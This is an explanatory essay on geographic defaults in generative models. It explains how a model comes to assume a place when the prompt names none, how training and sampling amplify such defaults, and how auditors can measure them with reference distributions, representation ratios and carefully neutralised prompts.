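# Geographic defaults in generative models and how to audit them

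## What a geographic default is and where in the system it arises

A geographic default is the place, or the distribution of places, that a generative model's outputs assume when the prompt names none. Many prompts name no place. For example, the correct answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" is 911 in the United States and Mexico but 112 in Spain. Similarly, an image generator asked for "a house" has to draw a roof that is flat or steep and made of tile, thatch, corrugated iron or something else, with some kind of plants in front. These details place the house in some part of the world, although the user never mentioned one.

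An underspecified prompt leaves out something the answer depends on, and both requests leave out the place. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea more broadly, to any omission after which "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Its example is a travel assistant whose instructions never mention visas. A missing country fits this definition, since 911 and 112 are each the correct emergency number in some countries.

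### Why people leave the place out

The philosopher Paul Grice saw conversation as a cooperative activity with rules that speakers mostly follow without noticing. Two of the rules in his *Logic and Conversation* (1975) are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026), which introduces LocQA, a test set of questions that name no place, cites Grice for the point that speakers omit "obvious" information. This is the paper's interpretation, and Grice himself called the rule against saying too much "disputable" because excess information might merely waste time. For places, though, the interpretation seems fair. A woman in Seville who asks her neighbour for the emergency number does not add "in Spain", because both of them are there. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* describes the general pattern, in which the background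 that speakers assume they share guides what they choose to say.

When the same woman types the same words into a chat window, she loses the shared background that made her question complete in Seville. A language model is not in any country, so her question lacks a location unless some other text supplies one.

She could add the country, but that changes the request a little. Grice noticed that listeners given more information than they need may look for a special point in it. "A house in Spain" can read as a request for a house that looks Spanish, when she only wanted one like those on her street.

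Writers, like speakers, often leave out what they expect their audience to know, and models learn from what they write. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) describes the effect as reporting bias. Text may seldom mention that grass is green, because readers already know. Similarly, a local newspaper in Ohio that tells people to dial 911 does not name the country, so the number enters the training text without the country it applies to. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that very large models overcame part of the bias when asked about the typical colours of things. Colour is an easier case than emergency numbers, though, because a banana is yellow in every country, while the emergency number depends on where you are.

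A text model can avoid filling the gap by asking which country the user means, and sometimes that is the best reply. It can also list several answers, but then it is still choosing which places to include. Mor-Lan and colleagues show a reply to a question in Korean about the user's phone code that gives the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, but no others. An image generator that returns a picture can't avoid the choice, and if it draws four houses instead of one, it makes the choice four times.

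### Knowing a place and selecting it

Four different findings are often called geographic bias. They need different tests and fixes, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

The simplest case is ignorance. Someone asks for the emergency number in Mali and gets a wrong number because the model lacks the fact or cannot produce it. Since the user named the country, this is not a geographic default.

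A model can know a local fact and still not use it. Here, "know" means that the model answers correctly when the prompt names the place. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish this capability from a propensity, which is what the model answers when the prompt leaves the choice open. In one example from their paper, a model was asked in French for the date of the constitution and gave 17 September 1787, when the United States Constitution was signed. French is an official language of 29 countries, and the United States is not one of them. If the same model gives the right French date when the prompt names France, it knew that date but selected the American one. The explicit–implicit gap is the difference between a model's performance when the prompt names the place and when the model has to infer it. Research on models' internals also supports the distinction. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized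 Generation* (2026) reports internal signals for many cultures in models whose unprompted writing is overwhelmingly Anglophone, and *The Culture Within* (2026) starts from the observation that a model may encode a norm without relying on it.

A default in the strict sense appears when the prompt contains no clue to the user's location. Answering the English question about the emergency number with "911" is an example, even though the answer is not false. One reply is weak evidence of a default, which is a pattern across many replies and can differ between models and between questions. *CulTrace* (2025), which extracts intermediate guesses from a model's layers, found that the recurring wrong guess was Japan in a Llama model and the United States in a Gemma model. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that models which named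 a country for an unknown user mostly named the United States, yet gave temperatures in Celsius and prices in dollars, a combination that fits Ecuador better. A default is not a fault in itself. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, regard a narrow default as a useful fallback so long as the user can override it, as with a recipe assistant that suggests meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

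A stereotyped depiction is a narrow picture of a place that the prompt does name. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi asked OpenAI's systems for "an image of Vienna" and kept getting the same few landmarks. One picture has St. Stephen's Cathedral in front and the State Opera behind it, a view that is not possible from that spot in the real city. A developer who tries to fix a default by silently changing "a house" to "a house in Kenya" may therefore get stereotyped images of Kenya.

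### The layers at which a place can enter

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, then a sampling step picks one and the program adds it to the text. A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. The most familiar design, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by the prompt. Because each request starts from new noise, a hundred requests for "a house" produce a hundred different pictures, and the places they depict form a distribution.

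Geographic defaults first arise in the training data. Some countries contribute far more text and photographs to the web than others. The pages that matter for a given prompt are those that resemble it, so the answer to an English question about emergency numbers draws mainly on English pages about emergency numbers. The mix of countries in those pages may be very different from the mix in the whole dataset.

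A developer first uses this data to build a base model, which is trained only to continue text and not yet to act as an assistant. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), this stage yields a model whose output distribution matches that of its training text. So if two in five suitable continuations in the training text are set in one country, roughly two in five of the base model's continuations will be set there too.

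Post-training covers all training after the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes three stages in the main recipe for the open model family Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and desired answers, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A geographic default can arise at any stage. If every example answer to the emergency question is "911", a model that fits its examples perfectly gives 911 every time. Preference training can introduce a default less directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A rater with no opinion about countries may therefore still favour the more familiar setting.

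The text surrounding the user's words can also influence which place the model assumes. A system prompt, which the company running the service places ahead of the conversation, may contain a country, a currency or a date format. Earlier turns of the conversation count as well. Miao and colleagues planted cues such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. A place that results from such cues is not the model's default. This is one reason the same question can get different answers in a company's app and through its programming interface.

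Image services often add a step called prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users typically cannot switch it off, and that programmers can see the rewritten prompt but it does not appear on the web page. "A house" might become "a two-storey suburban house with a white porch and a neat lawn". The language model has then chosen most of the geographic detail, and an auditor who looks only at the finished picture will wrongly blame the image model.

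The image model uses patterns from its training images to fill in whatever the prompt still leaves open. Even a prompt that specifies a suburban house with a porch can leave open the type of window and the car in the drive.

The last stage is sampling, the rule for turning probabilities into a choice. Sampling adds no information about any place, but it can greatly change how often a place appears.

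### How 40 per cent becomes 80

The most common place in the data can make up a far larger share of the outputs, and sometimes a different place becomes the most common. All the figures about places in the arithmetic below are invented.

Suppose a model can set an answer in any of ten places. Place A supplies 40 per cent of the relevant data, and the other nine supply about 6.7 per cent each. A supplies six times as much as any other place, though most of the data comes from elsewhere. A base model that matched this data would set 40 per cent of its answers in A.

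Now change the sampling temperature, a setting that makes choices more or less adventurous. At temperature T the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing happens. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and six to one becomes thirty-six to one. A has 36 parts, the nine rivals have one part each, and 36 out of 45 is 80 per cent. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the likeliest option, and A appears every time. (The sum pretends that a single token settles the place. In real text several tokens may each carry a bit of it, and the figures come out less neatly.)

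Post-training can reach the same 80 per cent with the temperature left at 1. The usual method maximises reward while a penalty, of strength β, holds the model near its starting point. Its ideal end state, which Dierking and colleagues give in a slightly different notation, is

new share ∝ base share × exp(reward / β)

For the share of answers set in A to rise from 40 to 80 per cent, those answers need six times the weight of the others (0.4 × 6 = 2.4, against 0.6 for the rest, and 2.4 / 3.0 = 80 per cent). Because of the exponential, a weak preference among raters is enough to produce that factor. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and proves that with two competing answers the model multiplies its starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1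 that is the tenth power, and the tenth root of six is about 1.2, so raters would need to prefer the answer set in A only about 54 or 55 times in a hundred. In the paper's example, an 80 per cent majority among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent of outputs.

The two effects compound. If post-training has already raised A's share to 80 per cent, A is 36 times as likely as each rival, and a temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio to 1,296 to one. A then accounts for more than 99 per cent of outputs, although it made up 40 per cent of the data.

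These formulas describe the optimum of training, which real training usually doesn't reach. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models don't always collapse onto a few outputs, and that some produce outputs more varied than the data they should match.

Reweighting can also make a place the most common in a model's outputs when it was not the most common in the training data. Suppose answers set in B, one of the nine small places, get a weight of twelve, perhaps because most of the people who wrote the example answers live there. B now has 12 parts, A has its original 6 and the other eight places have one each. B takes 46 per cent of outputs and A takes 23, although A still supplies six times as much data as B. So an auditor who finds 80 per cent of a model's houses in one country cannot infer that country's share of the training data, which may have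 been 80 per cent, 40 per cent or much lower.

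## Choosing what to compare the outputs with

An auditor who finds that half of the houses a model generates are in the United States can't call this a bias until she decides how often the country should appear. A model is biased towards the United States only if the country appears more often than that. The shares she chooses for all the countries make up the reference distribution.

The choice of comparison can change the result several-fold. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, calculated how likely language models were to complete sentences such as "I live in" with the name of each country. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was nine times as likely to name Canada as Pakistan. If all countries should be equally likely, the model favours Canada by a factor of nine. If likelihood should be proportional to population, the factor is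 about 54, because Pakistan has about six times as many people as Canada. Schwöbel and colleagues used the number of English speakers, which makes the factor close to 36, because Pakistan has almost four times as many as Canada.

### Five possible references

The simplest reference gives every country the same share. It needs no data, and it suits an auditor who wants to know how wide a range of places the model can draw on, since each country has its own laws, phone numbers and ways of building houses. But it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. It also depends on borders, so if a country splits in two, the same territory gets twice the share.

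World population counts each person equally, and good figures exist for nearly every country. It is an attractive standard for image generators, because people can look at pictures whatever language they speak. It works badly for text because it doesn't account for the language of the prompt. India and China have a little over a third of the world's people, but nobody would expect a model to name one of them a third of the time when it completes the Greek for "I live in".

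Counting the speakers of the prompt's language solves that problem, but good data are hard to find. Schwöbel and colleagues, who chose this method for that reason, took their figures for 127 countries from a Wikipedia list. They warn that proficiency is often self-reported and that standards for it differ greatly between regions. Most of the countries without figures are in central Africa, and an audit cannot detect that a model erases a country if the reference has no figure for it. Mor-Lan and colleagues found no single authoritative source of speaker counts for LocQA, so they combined censuses with reports by linguistic observatories. For India, they had to apply percentages from the 2011 census to the 2024 population. They counted everyone with a working command of a language. Counting only native speakers would have cut India's share of English speakers to almost nothing.

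For a question with a local answer, such as the emergency number, the best comparison is with where the service's users live. Outside auditors rarely have data on this. The company does, but who uses the service now depends partly on how well it has worked. If a chatbot keeps giving Kenyans American phone numbers, some of them will stop using it. Kenya's share of users will then fall, and a later audit may find that the model assumes Kenya about as often as that share warrants, even if the model has not improved.

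The last candidate is how common the subject of the picture is in each country. This fits our expectation that a beach should be in a country with a coast. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used it to judge image datasets in *Where Do Images Come From?*, but could find reliable counts for only eight of their twenty subjects. Countries publish figures on houses, cars and hotels, but not on things like wedding dresses. Even a good count may measure the wrong thing. Sweden's island count is far higher than Indonesia's because it includes a great many uninhabited rocks, which few people have in mind when they ask for a picture of an island. Counts of things people buy, such as cars, also favour rich countries.

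None of the five references suits every audit. Users' locations matter most when the answer is a fact that differs between countries, and population or object counts make more sense for pictures and stories. Surveys won't identify one best reference, since Basu and colleagues cite earlier research that found people's perception of good geographical representation varied by region. An auditor with no strong reason to prefer one reference can report her results under two or three.

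### The representation ratio and the erasure set

With a reference in hand, the auditor can calculate a representation ratio for each country:

representation ratio = output share / reference share

A ratio of 1 means the country appears as often as the reference implies, and a ratio of 2 means it appears twice as often.

In an invented example, a model sets 50 per cent of its houses in a country that has 4 per cent of the world's people, 20 per cent of the speakers of the prompt's language and 60 per cent of the service's users. Dividing 50 by each of these percentages gives ratios of 12.5, 2.5 and 0.83. The same outputs therefore show the country far too often, somewhat too often or slightly too seldom, depending on which group they are compared with.

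The auditor also needs a threshold, because no model will match a reference exactly. Schwöbel and colleagues count a country as erased when its reference share is more than r times its output share, or equivalently when its representation ratio is below 1/r. They used r = 3, and the erased countries form the erasure set. Basu and colleagues lowered r to 1.5 to catch smaller deviations. They count a country as overrepresented if its ratio is at least 1.5 and underrepresented if its ratio is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

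| Reference share of the invented country | Representation ratio | Verdict at r = 3 | Verdict at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (world population) | 12.5 | overrepresented | overrepresented |
| 20% (speakers) | 2.5 | neither | overrepresented |
| 60% (users) | 0.83 | neither | neither |

The threshold matters at least as much for all the other countries. Under the population reference they should have 96 per cent of the houses between them, but they have 50 per cent. If all their shares shrink by the same factor, each one's reference share is 1.92 times its output share. They are then all in the erasure set at r = 1.5, but the set is empty at r = 3, even though one country appears 12.5 times as often as it should. An audit that reports only the erasure set at r = 3 would miss this model's default.

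Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 for a mathematical reason. They wanted a score for how badly a model erases countries as well as a list of which ones, and they defined it as

erasure score = sum, over the erasure set, of reference share × log(reference share / output share)

If one country has a reference share of 8 per cent and an output share of 2, and another has 0.4 and 0.1, both fall short by a factor of four. With natural logarithms, the larger country adds about 0.11 to the score and the smaller one about 0.006. The ratio lets small countries count, and the weight in front of it reflects how many people each shortfall affects. If the sum runs over all countries instead of only the erased ones, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Among whole-number cutoffs for counting a country as erased, 3 brought the erasure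 score closest to the full divergence for all the models tested.

That makes 3 a convenient threshold, but it doesn't show that a country is unharmed when it appears half as often as it should. The researchers mention that law or ethics might suggest a different value. For example, a 1979 guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sets the threshold for a "substantially different rate of selection" in hiring at 80 per cent, which corresponds to r = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

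At r = 3, with English speakers as the reference, 22 of the 127 countries were in the erasure set of at least one of the ten models. Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were in all ten sets. Schwöbel and colleagues read the probabilities from the models instead of counting places in generated text, so they could measure even very small shares. They expect erasure to be worse in generated text because common sampling methods discard unlikely words. The models were base models from 2019 to 2023, so the list of erased countries may be different for today's assistants.

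They also scored one of the ten, GPT-NeoX, against a second reference. Its erasure score was 0.46 against the world's English speakers but 0.08 against the number of times its training data mentions each country. GPT-NeoX is therefore close to its data and far from the English-speaking population, and whether that is accurate or biased depends on which of the two you think a language model should resemble.

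The formula doesn't settle that question. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which analyses published definitions of erasure, has to infer from the calculation what the researchers regard as appropriate. Its example is that if 10 per cent of English speakers are Indian, a model should give "I live in India" a probability of 10 per cent. That standard is open to challenge because many Indians who speak English at work write about their homes in Hindi or Tamil. Even a perfectly representative sample of English writing about home might therefore mention India less often than the share of speakers suggests.

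### What a model can do besides guessing

A model that doesn't know the user's country has options besides guessing silently, asking for the country, or listing several answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve people who want different answers. It can give the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), faithfully adopt a particular perspective when steered to it (steerable pluralism), or vary its answers in the same proportions as those of a target population (distributional pluralism). These categories also work well for questions that depend on place, except that each user needs only one emergency number, while several answers to a moral question may be reasonable for the same person.

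Listing several answers is the Overton approach. "911 in the United States, 112 in the European Union, 999 in the United Kingdom" is a good reply for most people who live in those places, but readers have to skip the numbers they don't need, and someone in Mali isn't given their local number. The approach also doesn't suit longer documents, because a user who asks for a tenancy agreement is unlikely to want forty national versions.

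Inferring the place from the language or the user's location is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts both cultural alignment and personalization in that category. A correct inference gives the user a short, correct answer with no effort, but she may not notice a wrong one. Language is a weak clue for a Spanish speaker in Texas, who needs 911, not 112. Location data is a stronger clue, but using it reduces privacy somewhat, and it misleads when someone in Berlin is writing a story about Lagos.

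Asking "Which country are you in?" leaves the decision with the user, but it delays the answer by a turn, which is too long to wait in an emergency such as a kitchen fire. An agent working on a long task overnight may have nobody to ask.

The distributional approach varies the place from one output to the next. It suits an image generator that returns four houses at a time, because the user can pick one. It is a poor choice for facts, because the same person would sometimes get the wrong emergency number. It also requires the developer to choose a reference distribution for a target population, just as the auditor does.

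Assuming one location is quickest for the user, but it gives everyone elsewhere a wrong answer without warning. Most of that harm disappears if the model states its assumption. "In the United States, dial 911" is only a few words longer than "911", and a reader in Spain can see that it doesn't apply to her.

A model that always asks which country the user means has no output shares, so the auditor can't calculate a representation ratio. If a reply lists three countries, the auditor has to decide whether to count each as one or as a third.

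### When a default is reasonable

Some arithmetic supports Dierking and colleagues' defence of defaults as a fallback. Suppose 60 per cent of a service's users live in country A and 40 per cent in country B (invented figures again), and each wants the local emergency number. A model that always assumes A is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that matches the users, assuming A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Whatever the shares, matching the users never gives more right answers than always assuming the most common country. Yet the matching model would get a perfect representation ratio of 1 for both countries, while the model that always assumes A would score 1.67 for A and 0 for B, and an auditor would put B in the erasure set.

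The place also doesn't matter for many requests. A parent who wants a bedtime story about a lost dog probably doesn't mind if it is set in Ohio, and would be annoyed to have to answer a question about the setting first. If she does care, she can name a place in the prompt.

The reply is that the fixed default fails the same people every time, and in the example they are 40 per cent of users. The matching model makes more mistakes, but it gives someone in B the right number in 40 per cent of cases instead of never. People in B also have to add the name of their country to the prompt, while people in A can just type "a house". Even then, people in B may get a stereotyped picture of their country.

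Researchers on cultural representation add that the harm of a default may be invisible in any single output. In 2023 Rida Qadri and colleagues asked people in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh about text-to-image models' pictures of their own cultures, and reported that, among other failures, the models amplify cultural defaults that are already dominant. One story set in Ohio does no harm, but if most generated stories are set in the United States, a child in Lahore will get few set in Pakistan. Schwöbel and colleagues also worry that generated text posted online becomes training data for later models, so a country that is already rare in outputs may become rarer. They borrow a phrase from Gerald Roche's work on the oppression of minority languages in Tibet, about people whose existence is "written out of the future". They did not measure this feedback, so it remains a plausible risk.

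The defence is strongest for facts, where each user needs one answer and stating the assumption is easy. It is weaker for stories and pictures, where no user needs the model to favour one country and a developer can spread the settings more widely without giving anyone a wrong answer.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec, and published the current version on 29 October 2026. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A request that doesn't specify a country is one such situation.

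OpenAI's new Model Spec favours openness over silent guessing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the new version with the previous one, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a model that receives an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German trade article, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is expensive. The example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are easy cases, and this is one of them. It gives little help with a recipe request, where the model has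 to choose between cups and grams and a wrong guess does little harm.

A new part of the Spec covers inference from context, which includes a user's location. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. So if an earlier message contained a French phone number, the model may answer for France, but must drop that assumption once the user asks about Belgium. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports a new default on following relevant social norms. If a user has not said where she is, the model must first guess whose norms are relevant. According to KIberblick, OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

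OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a separate statement from February, covers adapting a model to a whole country. The company wants its systems to use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect local norms and values, and it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule is part of OpenAI's principle of keeping an objective point of view, and it seems to be aimed at governments that would like a different account of history or politics. It does not seem to prevent a model from giving 112 as the emergency number in Spain and 911 in Mexico, since both are facts and localization only selects the relevant one. The statement gives no target shares for requests that name no place.

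Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives similar guidance on ambiguity. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

Google has come closest to describing a distribution, in explaining why its Gemini app drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several ethnicities. Google paused the app's pictures of people in February 2024 because of those images. It said that its users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. It had tuned the app to show a range but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The case concerned ethnicity, but a developer who varies the country for the prompt "a house" faces the same difficulty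 with "a house on the street where Anne Frank hid", which determines the country without naming it.

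## Writing prompts that leave the place open

Once the auditor has a reference distribution, she needs prompts that neither name a country nor hint at one. One word can be enough of a hint to change the answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) put a word from a particular culture before each question, such as the name of a local dish, currency, city or object. In every model and language they tried, this brought the answers much closer to those the model gave when the prompt stated the country.

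### Choosing items and removing clues

An item belongs in the set only if its answer or appearance differs between countries. For LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues looked for facts that change little over time, have a definite answer in each country and translate easily. Their 44 questions cover subjects such as parental leave, stop signs and the usual date format. They counted "not applicable" as a definite answer because some countries have never had a president.

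The right answer to an audit question should differ between the places the auditor wants to tell apart. If a model asked in Indonesian gives 21 as the legal drinking age, the auditor can't tell whether it has assumed Indonesia or the United States, because LocQA lists 21 for both. Among LocQA's questions in languages other than English, the American answer is also right locally for about 54 per cent of those on law and about 10 per cent of those on the state and country. *MAPLE* (2026) avoids the problem by pairing each ambiguous question, such as which football league is the top flight, with a second place where the right answer is different. For images, the auditor can generate a few pictures of each noun with five different countries named, and drop the noun if people can't tell the countries apart.

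Next, the auditor removes clues to location from the prompts. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied which country's rules chatbots apply to questions about taxes, work and public services. They took topics from legal datasets and international agreements, rewrote 60 of them as short phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and deleted country names, statutes, agencies and local terms by hand. An auditor should also look for currencies, brands, postcodes and holidays. "A Thanksgiving dinner" points to North America, but "a family dinner" could be anywhere.

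Spelling is harder to neutralise, because "colour" has no neutral spelling. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) draws on published lists of British and American differences, and an auditor can use such lists to find words to avoid. If she can't avoid a word, she can run both spellings and report both results. LocQA's English questions use "soccer", "middle schoolers" and "jaywalking", which are more common in the United States than in Britain, and this may explain a little of the American lead among English-speaking countries.

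Prompts written by a language model may also carry its biases or mention places by accident. Miao and colleagues warn that even their conversations with every cue removed may carry the biases of the Gemini model that wrote them. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, generated 1,320 questions about culture with GPT-5.1 and then had to check them by hand for accidental references to places.

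Removing cues about place can also make prompts unnatural. Few people type "Legal protections against discrimination" into a chatbot, and Wang and Suresh describe their prompts as diagnostic probes, not a sample of real requests. The prompt set should include some ordinary sentences too. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked for natural questions but ruled out "your country" because a model doesn't have one.

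### Pairing each prompt with versions that name a country

Each open prompt needs companion prompts that name a country, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the model defaults to one country or lacks the facts about others. Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote theirs in the form "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?"

Veselovsky and colleagues asked each question in English and in a local language, with and without the sentence "I live in [country]." They measured the explicit–implicit gap as accuracy on the English prompt that names the country minus accuracy on the local-language prompt that doesn't. The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. Some of that gap may come from the model's poor Bengali, because the two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they name the country. Comparing the two Bengali prompts removes the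 language difference.

The named versions should include the country the auditor suspects is the default. In the same study, models did worse on English questions that named no country than on the same questions with the United States named, so the two are not equivalent.

Prompts that name a country test what a model knows, but their outputs are a poor target for open prompts. When Veselovsky and colleagues sampled 24 story prompts 30 times each, naming the country made the stories more alike. The average similarity between stories rose from 0.333 to 0.359 for Google's Gemma 2 27B, and it also rose for the other four models. A judge model also rated the stories with a named country as more stereotyped.

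### Translation, and language as a clue

A translator can accidentally specify a country that the original prompt left open. LocQA's guidelines called for the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which means the Israeli one. A German translator faces the same choice between "Parlament" and "Bundestag". Where a literal translation sounded odd, the guidelines allowed a more natural phrase as long as it kept the ambiguity.

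Speakers from more than one country should check each translation. A Spaniard may not notice that "móvil" marks a question about mobile phones as coming from Spain, since most Latin Americans say "celular". When dialects differed, LocQA's translators chose the more official phrase or, failing that, the one used in the most populous country. This rule tilts the wording towards large countries, and the researchers then found that models favour large countries.

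Even in a perfect translation, the language of the prompt is a clue to place. Wang and Suresh put their 60 topics to seven models in English and Chinese, under three system prompts, and labelled all 2,520 answers by hand. When the system prompt required a single answer, the models defaulted to the United States in 74.5 per cent of their answers to English prompts and to China in 53.3 per cent of their answers to Chinese prompts. The language shifted the answers in the same direction for all seven models, four American and three Chinese.

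A language rarely identifies one country. LocQA covers 20 countries for Spanish and seven each for English and French, and it leaves out many smaller French-speaking countries. Language is an even weaker clue to the location of people who live abroad. Since every prompt has to be in some language, the auditor should run the prompt set in several languages, compare the results in each with that language's own reference distribution, and describe an English result as the model's default in English.

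### What each question format can reveal

Free answers are closest to ordinary use. They can include a question about which country the user means, list several countries or avoid specifying one, so they show how often a model commits to a place. But many contain no place to count. In LocQA, 18.2 per cent of responses contained no answer that the judge model could use. Without a system prompt, only 37 per cent of the American models' answers and 44 per cent of the Chinese models' answers in Wang and Suresh's study settled on a single country.

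A forced choice gives the auditor a country nearly every time. Wang and Suresh's instruction to give one answer raised those figures to 76 and 72 per cent. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues added "in region/place" to each question, followed by "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." This is a good way to rank places, but it can change the ranking. When the system prompt required one answer, the share of single-country answers to English prompts that assumed the United States fell from 96 to 76 per cent for the American models and rose from 63 to 90 per cent for the Chinese models. A model told to pick a place for a question about traditional dances may also pick an interesting example, which may not be where it would assume the user lives.

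Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score, but the options name the candidate places, and models can pick an option because of its position. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore ran each two-option question in both orders and averaged the results. Options also make a model look more consistent than it is. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) asked models the same cultural questions in eight languages, with and without options. On a scale where 0 means the answers agree across languages no more than chance, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.58 with options and 0.24 without, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.31 and 0.07. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that subtle changes to survey-style tests can greatly shift conclusions about a model's cultural alignment.

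When a prompt for a story or image leaves the place open, the model's default shows in details such as names, food, roofs and weather. This default can differ from the model's answer when asked directly. According to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them but leaned male when they wrote media in local languages. That study concerns gender, but simply asking a model which country it is depicting could mislead an auditor in the same way. Stories and images can be hard to label by country, though, because a story may have no identifiable setting and a concrete house with a tin roof would fit dozens of countries.

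### Adding clues about the user on purpose

An auditor can also add clues one at a time, to see how much evidence a model needs before it leaves its default. Miao and colleagues did this with 4,992 conversations built around 172 images, for users from ten countries. Each conversation ended in a question about the image, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. There were six levels of evidence:

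- the question alone
- a conversation with neutral wording
- a conversation that stops after one cue, such as the user's name
- a conversation that stops after two cues, such as a name and a phone number
- the complete conversation with both cues
- the neutral conversation with "I am from" and the country added

At each level, the models had to name the user's country and answer the question in units that suited the user. For 3,672 of the conversations, on temperature, distance, speed, size and price, the right unit is a matter of fact. Accuracy in naming the country was near zero without cues, jumped to about 80 per cent with one cue and was almost perfect with two. Accuracy on units began at 30 to 60 per cent, rose much more slowly and still lagged with both cues. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. The models fell short even though the prompt included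 an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

Telling models to work out the user's background before answering largely fixed this. In the best model of each family, accuracy on units then matched or exceeded accuracy on countries, though smaller models kept a larger gap. The models could infer the country and knew the facts about units, but often failed to combine the two when they answered directly.

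The cues were clear enough that people who had lived in the countries concerned, and who took the task seriously, chose the right units 91 per cent of the time. They were right only 75 per cent of the time on American conversations mixed in as a control. The main limits are that the main test used only English conversations and that most of the models were small.

The unit scores also need a baseline. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so a model that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74 per cent of the time, by the study's counts. An auditor who copies the design should balance the countries or report that figure beside the results.

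*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller clue, the user's first name. The researchers took 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, told models "My name is" followed by a name, and asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. Four open models produced about 90,000 responses each, and GPT-4o mini answered a smaller set. A judge model marked whether each response leaned towards a given country's culture, and agreed with human labels 95 per cent of the time on a sample of 300 responses. Even without a name, the models leaned towards some countries, most often Japan and India, so the researchers subtracted each country's no-name score from its score with names.

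Korean and Russian names had the largest effects, raising the share of responses that leaned towards those countries by about 40 to 50 percentage points in a Llama model. Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had weak effects, and in some models they lowered the share. Averaged over countries, the share of culture-specific responses rose from 7.1 to 12.1 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. Names common to several countries mostly shifted responses towards the dominant one. For example, suggestions for "James" leaned towards the United States about 12 per cent of the time and towards Canada less than 1 per cent of the time.

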